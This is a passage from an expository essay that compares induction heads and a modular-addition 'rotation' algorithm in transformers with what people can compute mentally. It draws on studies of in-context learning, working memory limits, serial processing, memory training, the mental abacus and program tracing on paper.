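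Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more tentatively, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence for this as correlational. The proposal has not held up well for what most people mean by in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as naming a country's capital. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the most important function-vector heads were kept. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the conflict with earlier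 findings to the choice of measure. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads did reduce the difference in loss, which Olsson and colleagues had used as their measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between the roles of the two kinds of head.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start as induction heads during training, and they speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the network learn the other one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a model with a billion weights while ignoring its errors on every token that induction could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. But on tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, it got 22.1%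 right, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, and it still developed function-vector heads. The main comparison used one training run of each model, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that induction is irrelevant to learning from examples.

These corrections concern how much induction explains. The two-head account of how a network continues D R K P D still holds, although larger networks also have other ways of getting the same result. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, see this parallel use of varied mechanisms as one way such models differ from human thinking.

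### Could a person do it?

The answer depends on which task the person has to do.

If the sequence is on a printed page, the task is easy and requires no training or knowledge of transformers. The person only has to remember which letter she is looking for. Checking two words per second, she would find the earlier occurrence in a thousand-word text in about eight minutes at most.

Continuing the pattern is much harder for a person who hears the sequence only once. Most people could manage five letters. But if someone reads out forty unrelated words and then repeats one of them, the listener needs to have remembered what followed every word, because she couldn't know in advance which one would come back. Working memory holds only a few items, so she would soon fail. Familiar phrases are easier. Feucht and colleagues make this point about copying from a page, where a person has to copy random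 letters one by one but can copy English words in larger pieces.

A transformer does not have this problem in the same form, because it keeps a vector for every token in its input. Its predictions can still get worse with distance. The ordinary models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* predicted the repeated half of a sequence less well when the repeat came further from the original.

Neither of these tasks requires the person to do what an induction head does. Like any attention head, it scores every position and mixes all the values, rather than stopping when it finds a match.

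In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. They proved that two layers can compare several recent tokens at once and give partial matches some weight, and they found the predicted attention patterns in trained networks.

Suppose the head is reading the sequence K D R P D M K D and compares the last two letters, K D, with the two letters before each earlier position. R came after K D, so both letters match. M came after P D, so only the D matches. The other four positions with two letters before them have no matches. If each matching letter multiplies a position's weight by about 7.4, then R has a weight of 54.6, M has 7.4 and the others have 1 each. After rescaling, R gets 83%, M gets 11%, and D, P and K share the remaining 6%.

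Partial matches are useful when an exact match is rare or misleading. Older language models based on word counts blended their evidence in a similar way. If the multiplier is very large, only exact matches count and the head follows the simple rule. So a person who spots the repeat on the page will usually pick the same most likely letter as the head, but she has to do the weighting to get the head's probabilities.

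With eight letters and a calculator, she can do this on paper in a few minutes. But at each position, a head compares the query with the key at that position and with every earlier key, so the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. For 1,000 tokens, that makes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 scores.

In GPT-2's smallest version, queries and keys have 64 entries each, so each score takes 64 multiplications and one head's 500,500 scores take about 32 million. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about ten years without a break to calculate the scores for just one of the model's 144 heads. If she wanted only the next token, she could calculate 1,000 of the induction head's scores instead of all 500,500, but she would still need notes from the first layer for every position.

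A person could usually predict the network's answer by looking for the repeated token, but she would be using a different procedure from the network's, as she would if she added 50 and 90 in the ordinary way.

### Recall without effort

People often continue a pattern without trying, although we have assumed so far that the person works through the task deliberately. Someone who hears the first line of a familiar song may recall the next line with no sense of having searched for it. Human memory might therefore do something like induction automatically.

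Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, explored this possibility using a standard memory experiment called free recall. Participants study a list of words one at a time and then recall them in any order. They tend to follow one word with another that was near it on the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Ji-An and colleagues reproduced this pattern using data from 171 people.

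Psychologists explain the pattern with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. It assumes that each word becomes linked in memory to a slowly changing mental context, a kind of fading record of what came before. The context changes as follows:

new context = ρ × old context + β × contribution of the current word

The number β sets how strongly each new word enters the context, and ρ keeps the context's length at 1. In a simple version where β is 0.7 and all the words are different, ρ is about 0.71.

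Suppose a person studies D, R, K and P. With β at 0.7, D is present in the context at a strength of 0.7 when R arrives, 0.5 when K arrives and about 0.36 when P arrives. If D is later used as a cue, recall therefore favours R, then K, then P. With β at 1, the old context disappears at every step, so D leads only to R, as it would with a perfect induction head. With β at 0.7, the model can skip a letter, as people sometimes do. The full model also produces some backward recall, because remembering a word can bring back the context that preceded it.

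Ji-An and colleagues showed that the equations of CMR can be rewritten as two linked attention heads, similar to the version of induction that uses positions. A cue word retrieves the context in which it appeared, and that context retrieves the words linked to it. CMR stores all these links together in tables of associations. Multiplying the cue by one of these tables gives the same result as comparing the cue with every past word and adding up the weighted answers. If the brain works like this, it could respond to many past items at once without going through a list of scores.

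The researchers then compared CMR with heads in 12 language models. They plotted how much attention each head gave to tokens at different distances from the earlier occurrence, and adjusted four values in CMR to fit the curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve that also had four adjustable values. The fitted values of β fell in a similar range to those found in people. In most of the models where the researchers tested it, removing the most CMR-like heads harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads.

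This is good evidence that some attention heads and human recall have similar biases, but much weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm. Ji-An and colleagues compared the heads with CMR, a model of human behaviour, rather than directly with brains, and a different process could produce similar curves. CMR also fitted a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and such a head would not continue the pattern.

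The procedures also differ, because CMR's context changes one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the positions in its input together. Ji-An and colleagues say it's unclear whether CMR describes how larger transformers work. They also caution that some other property of the heads they removed could explain the harm to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt later found to be a poor guide to learning from examples.

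### Deliberate and automatic execution

But if future research showed that human memory runs something like induction, would that mean a person can carry out the algorithm in her head?

In one sense this would count as executing the procedure in her head, since the computation would take place in her brain. But we have used the phrase to mean taking the steps deliberately. A person who does this knows which step she is on, can report an intermediate result, and can change a step to see what happens. If R simply comes to mind after D, she can do none of this. For example, she can't say how strongly K competed with R, or work out what would have happened with a different β.

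Vision is a clearer example. People with normal binocular vision constantly match the images from their two eyes, but they can't inspect the process. Marr and Poggio could do this matching too, but the first algorithm they proposed for it was wrong.

The same would be true of induction. Someone may have an excellent memory for lists without having heard of CMR, and studying its equations may not improve a person's recall. A person also couldn't use automatic recall to check an explanation of a particular network, because her answer would depend on her own memory's settings and associations, which might not match the network's.

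Deliberate procedures rely on automatic steps, so there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of execution. A person scanning a page for a D recognises each letter without knowing how she does it. She might also use recall on purpose, by saying "D" to herself and waiting for something to come to mind. In both cases she chooses the larger steps and her brain carries out the smaller ones. She can find the repeated letter this way because recognising a D is a single step for her. But the attention head's steps include comparing lists of 64 numbers, applying an exponential function and mixing the values, and she has no automatic process she can use for these.

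## What stops a person from running such a procedure mentally?

Someone who carries out a procedure in her head has to remember its intermediate results and take its steps in order. Psychologists have found limits on both. Working memory, the mental system that holds and manipulates information for a short time, has room for only a few items. People can also do only about one deliberate mental operation at a time, a limit called the serial bottleneck. The two limits are separate, so a person with unlimited memory would still be slow.

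### How many items fit

The most famous estimate comes from the psychologist George Miller, who in 1956 put the limit at seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan lowered it in 2001 to about four, plus or minus one. Each item is a chunk, a group of elements that the person has learned as a unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 count as one item rather than four for someone who recognizes them as the year the Second World War ended.

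Repeating a list tests only storage, but carrying out an algorithm also requires processing what is stored. *When Capacity Matters* (Price, Catrambone and Engle, 2007) describes tests that combine storage and processing. In one, participants solve simple maths problems while remembering a list of words, and are scored on how many words they recall while getting the problems right.

Another measure of the limit is how many variables a person can consider together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, proposed defining capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can handle instead of the number of items. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested this on 30 academics who were used to reading statistical graphs. Each problem showed bar graphs of made-up data and a sentence about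 them that the participant had to complete.

In one problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, which is a two-way interaction. If the difference between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way, and the participant has to consider all three variables together. People normally split a problem into easy pieces, which the researchers wanted to prevent. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step.

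In a study by Halford and his colleagues, participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers compared each harder problem with a pair of simpler ones that had about as much text and as many bars in total, so the amount of reading does not explain the difference. After the four-way problems, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland (2005). The researchers concluded that people can process about four variables at most.

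The experiment doesn't establish Halford's further claim to the university that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. Mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by writing equations and dealing with one part at a time, even if they can't picture the whole.

This limit probably matters more for understanding the rotation method than for carrying it out. A candidate's score on one circle depends on four variables: the inputs a and b, the candidate c, and the frequency. But a, b and c affect the score only through a + b − c, so anyone who has noticed this can treat them as one variable. This doesn't shorten the arithmetic, because the network still has to work with the coordinates.

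### Tracing a program from memory

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) comes closest to directly testing mental execution. In four experiments, people worked out what short computer programs would produce. Each experiment had 15 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers first checked that participants could follow simple Python programs, and asked them not to write anything down during the experiments.

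The first experiment tested memory without any calculation. Participants saw ten expressions such as x = 4 for two seconds each, then gave the value of every variable in a new random order. They averaged 6.5 correct when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores varied widely, with five of the 15 participants averaging nine or more in both conditions. The averages slightly overstate what participants remembered, because the values were single digits and a forgotten one could be guessed one time in ten.

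In the second experiment, participants had to calculate the values and remember them. They saw a program one line at a time:

- x = 3 + 4
- t = x − 1
- b = t + x
- z = x − b

Each line of the 11-line program disappeared once the participant had entered its value, so by the fourth line she needed to remember that x was 7 and b was 13 to get the right answer, −6. The trial ended at the first mistake. Crichton and colleagues left out one participant who usually failed on the first line. The other 14 got to line 7.9 on average, counting a trial without mistakes as line 12.

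The researchers estimated that someone who fails at line 8 can hold about six variables, so the average failure at line 7.9 corresponds to about 5.9 variables. This is lower than the 6.5 letters in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that single-digit arithmetic does not reduce the number of variables a person can hold, but with so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

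Of the 101 trials that ended in a mistake, 53 produced an answer the participant could have reached by mixing up two remembered values. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, a person who gives 1 as the value of x − b has probably used t instead of b. The other 48 mistakes looked like ordinary miscalculations. They tended to come earlier, at a median of line 3.5, compared with line 7 for the mix-ups.

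This suggests that as memory fills up, people often still have the numbers but lose track of which variable each one belongs to. However, the way the researchers classified mistakes may explain some of the pattern. Late in the program there are many more pairs of values to mix up, so a miscalculation is more likely to match one of them by chance.

### Why seven pairs and four chunks can both be right

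Remembering about seven pairs, each a variable and a value, need not contradict Cowan's limit of four chunks, because the two figures measure different things. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan distinguishes people's ability to repeat information, which depends on the task, from a central memory store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

In Crichton and colleagues' first experiment, people could exceed the capacity of that store by repeating the pairs to themselves, joining two pairs into one chunk, or keeping a few in longer-term memory. Nothing interrupted them between the last pair and the first question. Earlier experiments with pairs of nouns had found that people remember about five out of ten, and Crichton and colleagues think their own figure was higher because they gave participants no distracting task.

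A long calculation is itself a distracting task, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to executing a network's algorithm. The values are also harder to remember, since the coordinates in the rotation method, such as −0.563, have three digits and a sign. Crichton and colleagues caution that people would probably remember fewer variables if each value were a list such as 1, 5, 7 instead of a single digit.

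### Losing intermediate results

Crichton and colleagues connect their findings with two older studies of mental arithmetic. In 1978, Graham Hitch studied errors in sums such as 138 + 326. A person who starts on the right gets 8 + 6 = 14 and has to remember the 4 while adding the tens and the hundreds. Hitch fitted a mathematical model to people's errors and concluded that the probability of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since.

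In 1990, Jamie Campbell and Neil Charness taught people an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers in their heads. For 47, it goes like this:

1. Find the distance to the nearest multiple of ten: 3.
2. Add it: 47 + 3 = 50.
3. Subtract it: 47 − 3 = 44.
4. Multiply 50 by the tens in 44: 50 × 40 = 2,000.
5. Multiply 50 by the units in 44: 50 × 4 = 200.
6. Add the two products: 2,200.
7. Square the distance from step 1: 9.
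8. Add it: 2,209.

Most of the participants' errors came from using one intermediate result in place of another, although none of these steps is hard and they had memorised the method. A person has to remember the 3, for instance, through steps 4 to 6, which don't use it.

The method works because (n + c)(n − c) + c² = n². Someone who knows this can work out a step she has forgotten, while someone who learned the steps by rote can't. But if she forgets the 2,200, she has to calculate it again like anyone else.

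### Choosing a different order

In their last two experiments, Crichton and colleagues let participants go back to any part of the program, so they no longer had to remember the instructions. The researchers wanted to see in what order people would work.

In the third experiment, the researchers blurred every expression except the one under the participant's mouse pointer, so they could see which line she was reading. They removed three participants for poor accuracy, leaving 12. In 45% of trials, participants started at the top and worked down, as a computer does. In the other 55%, they started with the last line and looked up each variable when they needed it. Nine of the 12 used the same strategy at least 70% of the time.

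Starting at the bottom seemed to put more strain on memory. Participants who did so went back to each line 1.37 more times on average, mostly to lines that combined other variables. This makes sense, because a person who interrupts one calculation to do another has to remember where she left off. The researchers treated these return visits as signs of forgetting, though some participants may just have been checking their work.

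The fourth experiment divided the program into functions, small named pieces that refer to one another, and showed one at a time. Crichton and colleagues expected most people to start with the main function and follow its references, but 14 participants started somewhere else in 54% of trials, often clicking through the functions and putting the answer together at the end. The researchers found this "somewhat bewildering". This time, the two strategies did not differ significantly in the number of return visits.

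So people do not necessarily execute a procedure in its written order, and the order affects what they have to remember. The programs in these experiments were short and artificial, and they lacked loops and variables that change value, both of which the rotation method needs.

### One operation at a time

A larger memory would not remove the serial bottleneck. Suppose a person must press one of two keys depending on whether a tone is high or low, and a fraction of a second after the tone she sees a letter she must name. She will name the letter later than she would have without the tone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and Harold Pashler reviewed research on it in 1994.

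When two tasks compete, people do them one after the other, whereas a network that adds by rotation scores all its candidate answers together. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the example of chess, where examining several lines of play at once would be a great advantage, yet even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The senses don't have this limit. Zheng and Meister point out that the retina sends the brain about a million signals at once, each the result of a local computation on the image.

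*The Brain's Router* offers an explanation for the difference. The brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel on familiar jobs such as recognising objects. To do an unfamiliar task, it has to connect them in a new chain, and a kind of switchboard makes these connections one at a time, taking 100 to 500 milliseconds per step. A simulation of this arrangement with artificial neurons produced the same sort of delay as in people. This makes the explanation plausible, but other mechanisms might produce the same delay.

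One step of an algorithm usually needs the result of the step before, whereas the two responses in the tone and letter task are independent of each other. In *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied nearly the simplest possible case of this dependence. Participants saw a digit, added 2 to it or subtracted 2 from it, and then said whether the result was larger or smaller than 5.

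People who had to add to or subtract from a digit and then compare the result with 5 mostly did the two operations in order, but they seemed to start comparing before they had finished the arithmetic. At first, they compared the digit on the screen with 5 instead of the result. With 4 + 2, the digit on the screen is smaller than 5, but the right answer is "larger". Doing part of the work in parallel seems to add a source of error here instead of saving a step. People could do each operation on its own even when the digit appeared too briefly for them to notice it, but they could chain the two only when they had consciously seen the digit. Sackur and Dehaene described chaining as slow, effortful and imperfect.

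Chaining also takes extra time. *The Cost of Serially Chaining Two Cognitive Operations* (2012) compared pairs of tasks in which the second needed the result of the first with pairs in which it did not. People were slower in the chained version, beyond the usual slowdown from doing two tasks in a row, and their response times varied more.

Even a sum that feels like a single step may take several. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* (2017), Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues asked adults to point to the answers to single-digit additions and subtractions on a number line. People's fingers first moved towards the larger of the two numbers, then turned gradually towards the answer, by an amount proportional to the smaller number. So the participants seem to have dealt with the two numbers one after the other.

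### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people think at about 10 bits per second, whereas the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is typing. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Most people are slower. In a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers that The New York Times (2024) describes, the average was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

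Other activities give broadly similar figures. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising a pack of cards about 18. Zheng and Meister also list about 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The estimate is therefore only good to within a factor of about five, which is enough for them because the gap they want to explain is a factor of a hundred million.

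People's impression that they take in far more than this whenever they look around is an illusion, according to Zheng and Meister. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and the rest seems sharp because it becomes so whenever they look at it.

Another objection is that the brain might unconsciously learn a great deal from what it sees. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180 degrees. But learning this takes only about 2 bits, because log₂(180/40) is about 2.

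That reply covers learning but not movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). His objection matters much less for deliberately running a procedure in one's head, which is a conscious task, than for claims about the whole brain.

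The estimate also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The rate therefore describes how fast people choose between outcomes that matter for the task, not how many mental steps each choice takes.

The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a poor guide to how long an algorithm would take. The product 0.341 × 0.586, rounded to three decimal places, has about a thousand possible values between 0 and 1, which is about 10 bits. At 10 bits per second, a person should find it in one second, but most people would need much longer, if they could do it in their heads at all. The figure of 100 to 500 milliseconds per step is more useful if one counts every small step.

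Nobody knows why people can do only one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and he called the fact that they can't "a deep mystery".

### The rotation method without paper

None of the experiments above asked people to carry out an algorithm recovered from a trained network. They used simpler tasks, most of them with small whole numbers, so applying their results to the rotation method and the induction head is an inference.

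Price and colleagues describe an experiment on modular arithmetic by Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, which is the closest in subject matter. Participants judged statements such as "62 and 18 are equal modulo 4" by subtracting 18 from 62 and checking whether 4 divides the result, 44. Problems with numbers above 20 or with borrowing required more working memory. People with higher working-memory scores did better on these problems, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers put everyone under pressure. So even ordinary subtraction and division can tax working memory, and the rotation method requires much more of it.

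Suppose a person wants to add 50 and 90 modulo 113 by rotation, and she already knows the sines and cosines by heart. On the first circle, the two inputs have coordinates (0.341, 0.940) and (0.586, 0.811). To find the first coordinate of their sum, she multiplies 0.341 by 0.586, which takes nine single-digit products, and remembers the result while she multiplies 0.940 by 0.811. She subtracts and gets −0.563. She still needs all four original coordinates to find the second coordinate of the sum, so she now has five three-digit numbers to remember. She has probably exceeded her working memory on the first of five circles, before scoring any candidate answers.

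Rounding to one decimal place would help, and the right answer leads by enough to allow it. The person would then have to remember ten values such as −0.6, which is about as much as the ten pairs in Crichton and colleagues' first experiment. A third of the participants in that experiment recalled nine or more pairs on average, so some people might manage to hold all ten values for a moment.

But she then has to remember these values through the 1,130 multiplications needed for scoring. If she had only a 1% chance of forgetting a particular value during each multiplication, her chance of still remembering it at the end would be about one in 86,000. She could rehearse the values between multiplications, but that would also take time and attention.

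Like Crichton and colleagues' participants, she could choose a different order. The table compares three ways of doing the same calculation. The last column shows how many numbers she has to remember from one score to the next, including her place in the procedure.

| Order of work | Multiplications | Numbers to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Score one candidate on all five circles, then go on to the next candidate | 1,150 | 15 |
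| Score all candidates on one circle, then go on to the next circle | 1,150 | 119 |
| Work out the sum's coordinates again each time she needs them | 3,390 | 7 |

With the second order, she needs only one circle's coordinates at a time, but she has to remember a running total for each of the 113 candidates. With the third, she remembers only the two inputs, the current candidate and circle, the running total, and the best candidate with its score. That is still more than four items, and she needs several more while she works out each circle. The third order also triples the number of multiplications.

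Swapping two values can still lead her to the wrong answer, even though the wide margin protects her from rounding errors. Swaps were the most common mistake in Crichton and colleagues' second experiment. Suppose she mixes up the sum's points on the circles for frequencies 42 and 52. The total for the right answer, 27, then falls from 5 to about 1.46, while the wrong answer 52 gets about 3.28. If she understands the algorithm, she can tell that something has gone wrong because no candidate scores the 5 that the right answer should, but she would not know which value to correct.

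Having to do the operations one at a time makes the rotation method impossible to carry out mentally mainly because it makes the memory problem worse. The whole calculation takes about 2,300 multiplications, additions and comparisons. If each were a single mental step of 100 to 500 milliseconds, a patient person could finish in 4 to 19 minutes. In practice most of the operations take several steps each, and they have to remember the other values the whole time.

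Numerical precision would be a serious problem if she used only one circle, because the wrong answer 35 almost ties with the right one at frequency 14. With five circles she can be much less precise, but she has five times as many coordinates to remember.

### The induction head without paper

Looking for the repeated letter on a page hardly strains either limit, but carrying out the head's actual calculation strains both, even for a person with the text in front of her. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each query, key and value consists of 64 numbers. If she goes through the text one position at a time, she has to remember the query's 64 numbers throughout, along with 64 running totals for the mixture of values and one for the sum of the weights, which makes 129 numbers. She would also need to know the keys and values, which are not printed on the page.

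Serial speed alone is a serious obstacle here. Scoring 1,000 positions against the last token takes 64,000 multiplications. Even if each took her only 100 to 500 milliseconds, the scores would take about two to nine hours.

Most people can't calculate the exponential function mentally, and it also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose a person rounds each of the 64 products to the nearest whole number before adding them up. The rounding errors partly cancel, and the attention head divides the total by 8, so the score will typically be wrong by about 0.3. After the exponential function, that error makes the position's weight about a third too large or a quarter too small.

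When one match is much better than the others, as in D R K P D, an error of that size would rarely change which token is most likely, but it would change the probabilities.

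## Can practice, imagery or paper remove the limits?

Most of the experiments on memory and mental arithmetic tested people on tasks they had hardly practised. With training or better tools, people can do much more. But they may get past a limit by switching to an easier procedure that gives the same answer, so we should check in each case whether they are still running the same algorithm.

### A runner who remembered 80 digits

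In the late 1970s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase studied a student with an ordinary memory who practised repeating lists of digits. At first he could repeat about seven digits. After more than 200 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat about 80.

The student was a keen long-distance runner who learned to treat groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a time, he turned it into an age or a date. He also arranged the groups in a fixed structure, so he knew where each one belonged in the list. His working memory does not seem to have grown. His groups stayed small, and when the researchers tested him on letters, he could still repeat only about six.

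In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts in many fields use long-term memory like this, and called it long-term working memory. Altmann and John (1995) explain in *A Preliminary Model of Expert Programming* that experts store information quickly and reliably as they work, and can then use it much like short-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch collected evidence from chess, medical diagnosis and a waiter who remembered orders, among other cases.

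Altmann and John applied the idea to an 80-minute recording of an experienced programmer. At one point she wondered aloud why a rule in her program was checking for a particular item. Six minutes and three screenfuls of output later, she remembered the check and scrolled back to find it. She made 17 searches like this for things that had been off the screen for at least a minute. She probably hadn't memorised the text, but she remembered seeing it, which was enough to find it again. The study covers only one programmer, and the recording doesn't show how much she could have done without the screen.

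A trained memory would help a person run the rotation method for adding modulo 113. The ten coordinates of the sum, once worked out, stay fixed while she scores the candidates. At three digits each they total 30 digits, well within the runner's span, so she could store them in long-term memory and use working memory for the running total and the best score so far. She would also have to memorise the table of 1,130 sines and cosines, or about 3,400 digits. That is a lot of work, but some people have memorised tens of thousands of digits of pi.

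She would then be running the same algorithm, because she would take the same steps and only store the results differently. So someone with an exceptional memory and a lot of training may be able to run the method mentally, although nobody seems to have tried. The runner's record doesn't prove this, because he only had to repeat the digits, and she would have to do about 2,300 operations while remembering hers. Training her memory would not speed up those operations.

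Practice can also replace the procedure with memory. Adults who know that 7 × 8 is 56 no longer add up eights, and a person who practised addition modulo 113 for long enough would start to remember answers. There are 6,441 pairs of numbers to learn if order doesn't matter. Someone who learned them all could answer immediately, but she would be relying on memory, as the network did early in its training.

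Practice works better for the induction rule, which continues a repeated pattern by finding what came after the current word last time. A common way to memorise a list is to picture each word interacting with the next. A person who hears "dog, piano" might imagine a dog playing the piano, so that hearing "dog" again brings back "piano". This resembles the version of induction that uses two attention heads, because the listener links each word to the one before it without knowing which link she will need. With training, she could probably do this for a list of forty words. But she would be following only the simple rule, without scoring every position or mixing the results.

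### Beads in the mind

Children in several Asian countries learn to do arithmetic on an imaginary abacus. They start with a real one, often the Japanese soroban, which has a column of beads for each digit. Each column has four beads worth 1 each and one bead worth 5, multiplied by the column's place value. After enough practice, they can picture the beads and move them mentally.

To add 50 and 90, an abacus user starts with the 5 bead in the tens column. There is no room to add 9 tens, so she adds 1 hundred and takes away 1 ten, which leaves 140. To reduce this modulo 113, she takes away 1 hundred and 1 ten, which leaves 30. She still has to take away 3, but the ones column is empty, so she takes away another ten and adds 7 ones, which leaves 27.

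A person adding on an imagined abacus executes the same algorithm in her head that she would on a real one, using the pictured beads to store her intermediate results. She isn't running the network's algorithm, because she is adding digits with carrying, as in the school method.

Michael Frank and David Barner worked with a group of children in India for *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), and concluded that mental abacus users hold the abacus in visual working memory as a series of separate columns. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues add in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016) that users seem limited to three or four columns at a time. The abacus therefore doesn't remove the limit on the number of items, but it lets each item hold a whole digit. Talking while calculating disrupts mental abacus users less than it disrupts untrained students, while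 moving their hands disrupts them much more. This suggests that they rely on images and practised movements instead of reciting numbers to themselves.

Barner and colleagues wanted to know whether the training improves working memory or mainly suits people whose working memory is already good. They ran a randomised trial at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, with 204 children aged 5 to 7 at the start. For three years, 100 of them had three hours a week of abacus lessons on top of their normal mathematics classes, and the other 104 had three extra hours a week of ordinary mathematics.

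The abacus group did better at arithmetic, but the training did not change basic cognitive abilities such as working memory. Children who started with better spatial working memory learned the technique better. The abacus group had been ahead on two of the four mathematics tests before the lessons began, so the researchers compared how much each child improved rather than final scores. Like the runner, the children seem to have learned to use their existing memory more efficiently.

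### Five imaginary dials

An equivalent for the rotation method might be five imaginary dials, one for each of the network's key frequencies. To add 50 and 90, a person would set each dial's pointer to the angle for 50, then turn it by the angle for 90. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the calculations that follow are our own.

Picturing 113 positions on a dial would be hopeless, since they are only about 3 degrees apart. But 24 marks are enough, because the right answer beats the others by a wide margin. If the person rounds every position to the nearest mark, the right answer will always be within one mark of the pointer on all five dials, and no wrong answer ever will be. The table shows the marks for 50 + 90.

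| Frequency | 50 | 90 | Pointer after turning | 27 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 35 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 41 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| 42 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

The wrong answer 43 passes on three dials but is five marks away on the dial for frequency 41 and nine away on the dial for frequency 52.

This is much easier than multiplying coordinates, but it would still be harder than using a mental abacus. Each dial has 24 positions, compared with ten on an abacus column. There are also five dials, and abacus users can picture only three or four columns at once, although a person could take the dials one at a time. She would have to learn where each of the 113 numbers lies on each dial, 565 positions in all. On the first dial, 14 numbers lie within one mark of the pointer, and she would have to remember them while she checked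 the other dials.

She would also have changed the algorithm. The network scores every candidate and picks the highest total, while she rejects any candidate that fails on one dial. Her method is close to McCracken and colleagues' approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, which also leaves out the graded scores. If she turned the pointer by counting marks, she would be adding modulo 24 instead of combining coordinates, and would need five modular additions to compute one.

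Imagery would help even less with an attention head's full calculation. An abacus column works as an image because a practised user can see its value at a glance. A query of 64 decimals has no such picture. Even if it did, people would need a way to compare it with a key's picture and get the right score.

### Writing down the state

Paper removes the memory problem more directly, and it doesn't change the algorithm as long as the person still carries out every step herself.

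Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, studied how much writing helps beginners trace programs. They gave students on an introductory programming course a test with five questions about reading code, along with blank paper they could use if they wanted. One question was about this program:

- Start with a = 10 and b = 3.
- For i = 1, 2 and 3 in turn, copy a into t, set a to i + b, and set b to t − i.

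After the first round, a is 4 and b is 9. After the second, they are 11 and 2, and after the third, 5 and 8. The steps are easy, but each new value replaces one the person has just used, and almost 95% of students wrote something down for this question.

The researchers analysed the notes of 65 students in detail. Students got 82.1% of the answers right when they listed the changing values of the variables, and 60.7% when they wrote nothing. An international study in 2004 had found a similar difference, 75% compared with 50%. Copying out parts of the program didn't seem to help, since students who did this also got 60.7% right.

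One of the five questions asked what a piece of code does instead of what it outputs for particular values. Only 20% of students wrote anything down while working on it, yet 78.5% got it right, the highest score on any of the reading questions. The question may just have been easy, but the result fits the distinction between describing a procedure and tracing it, since a student who can see what the code is for has less to write down.

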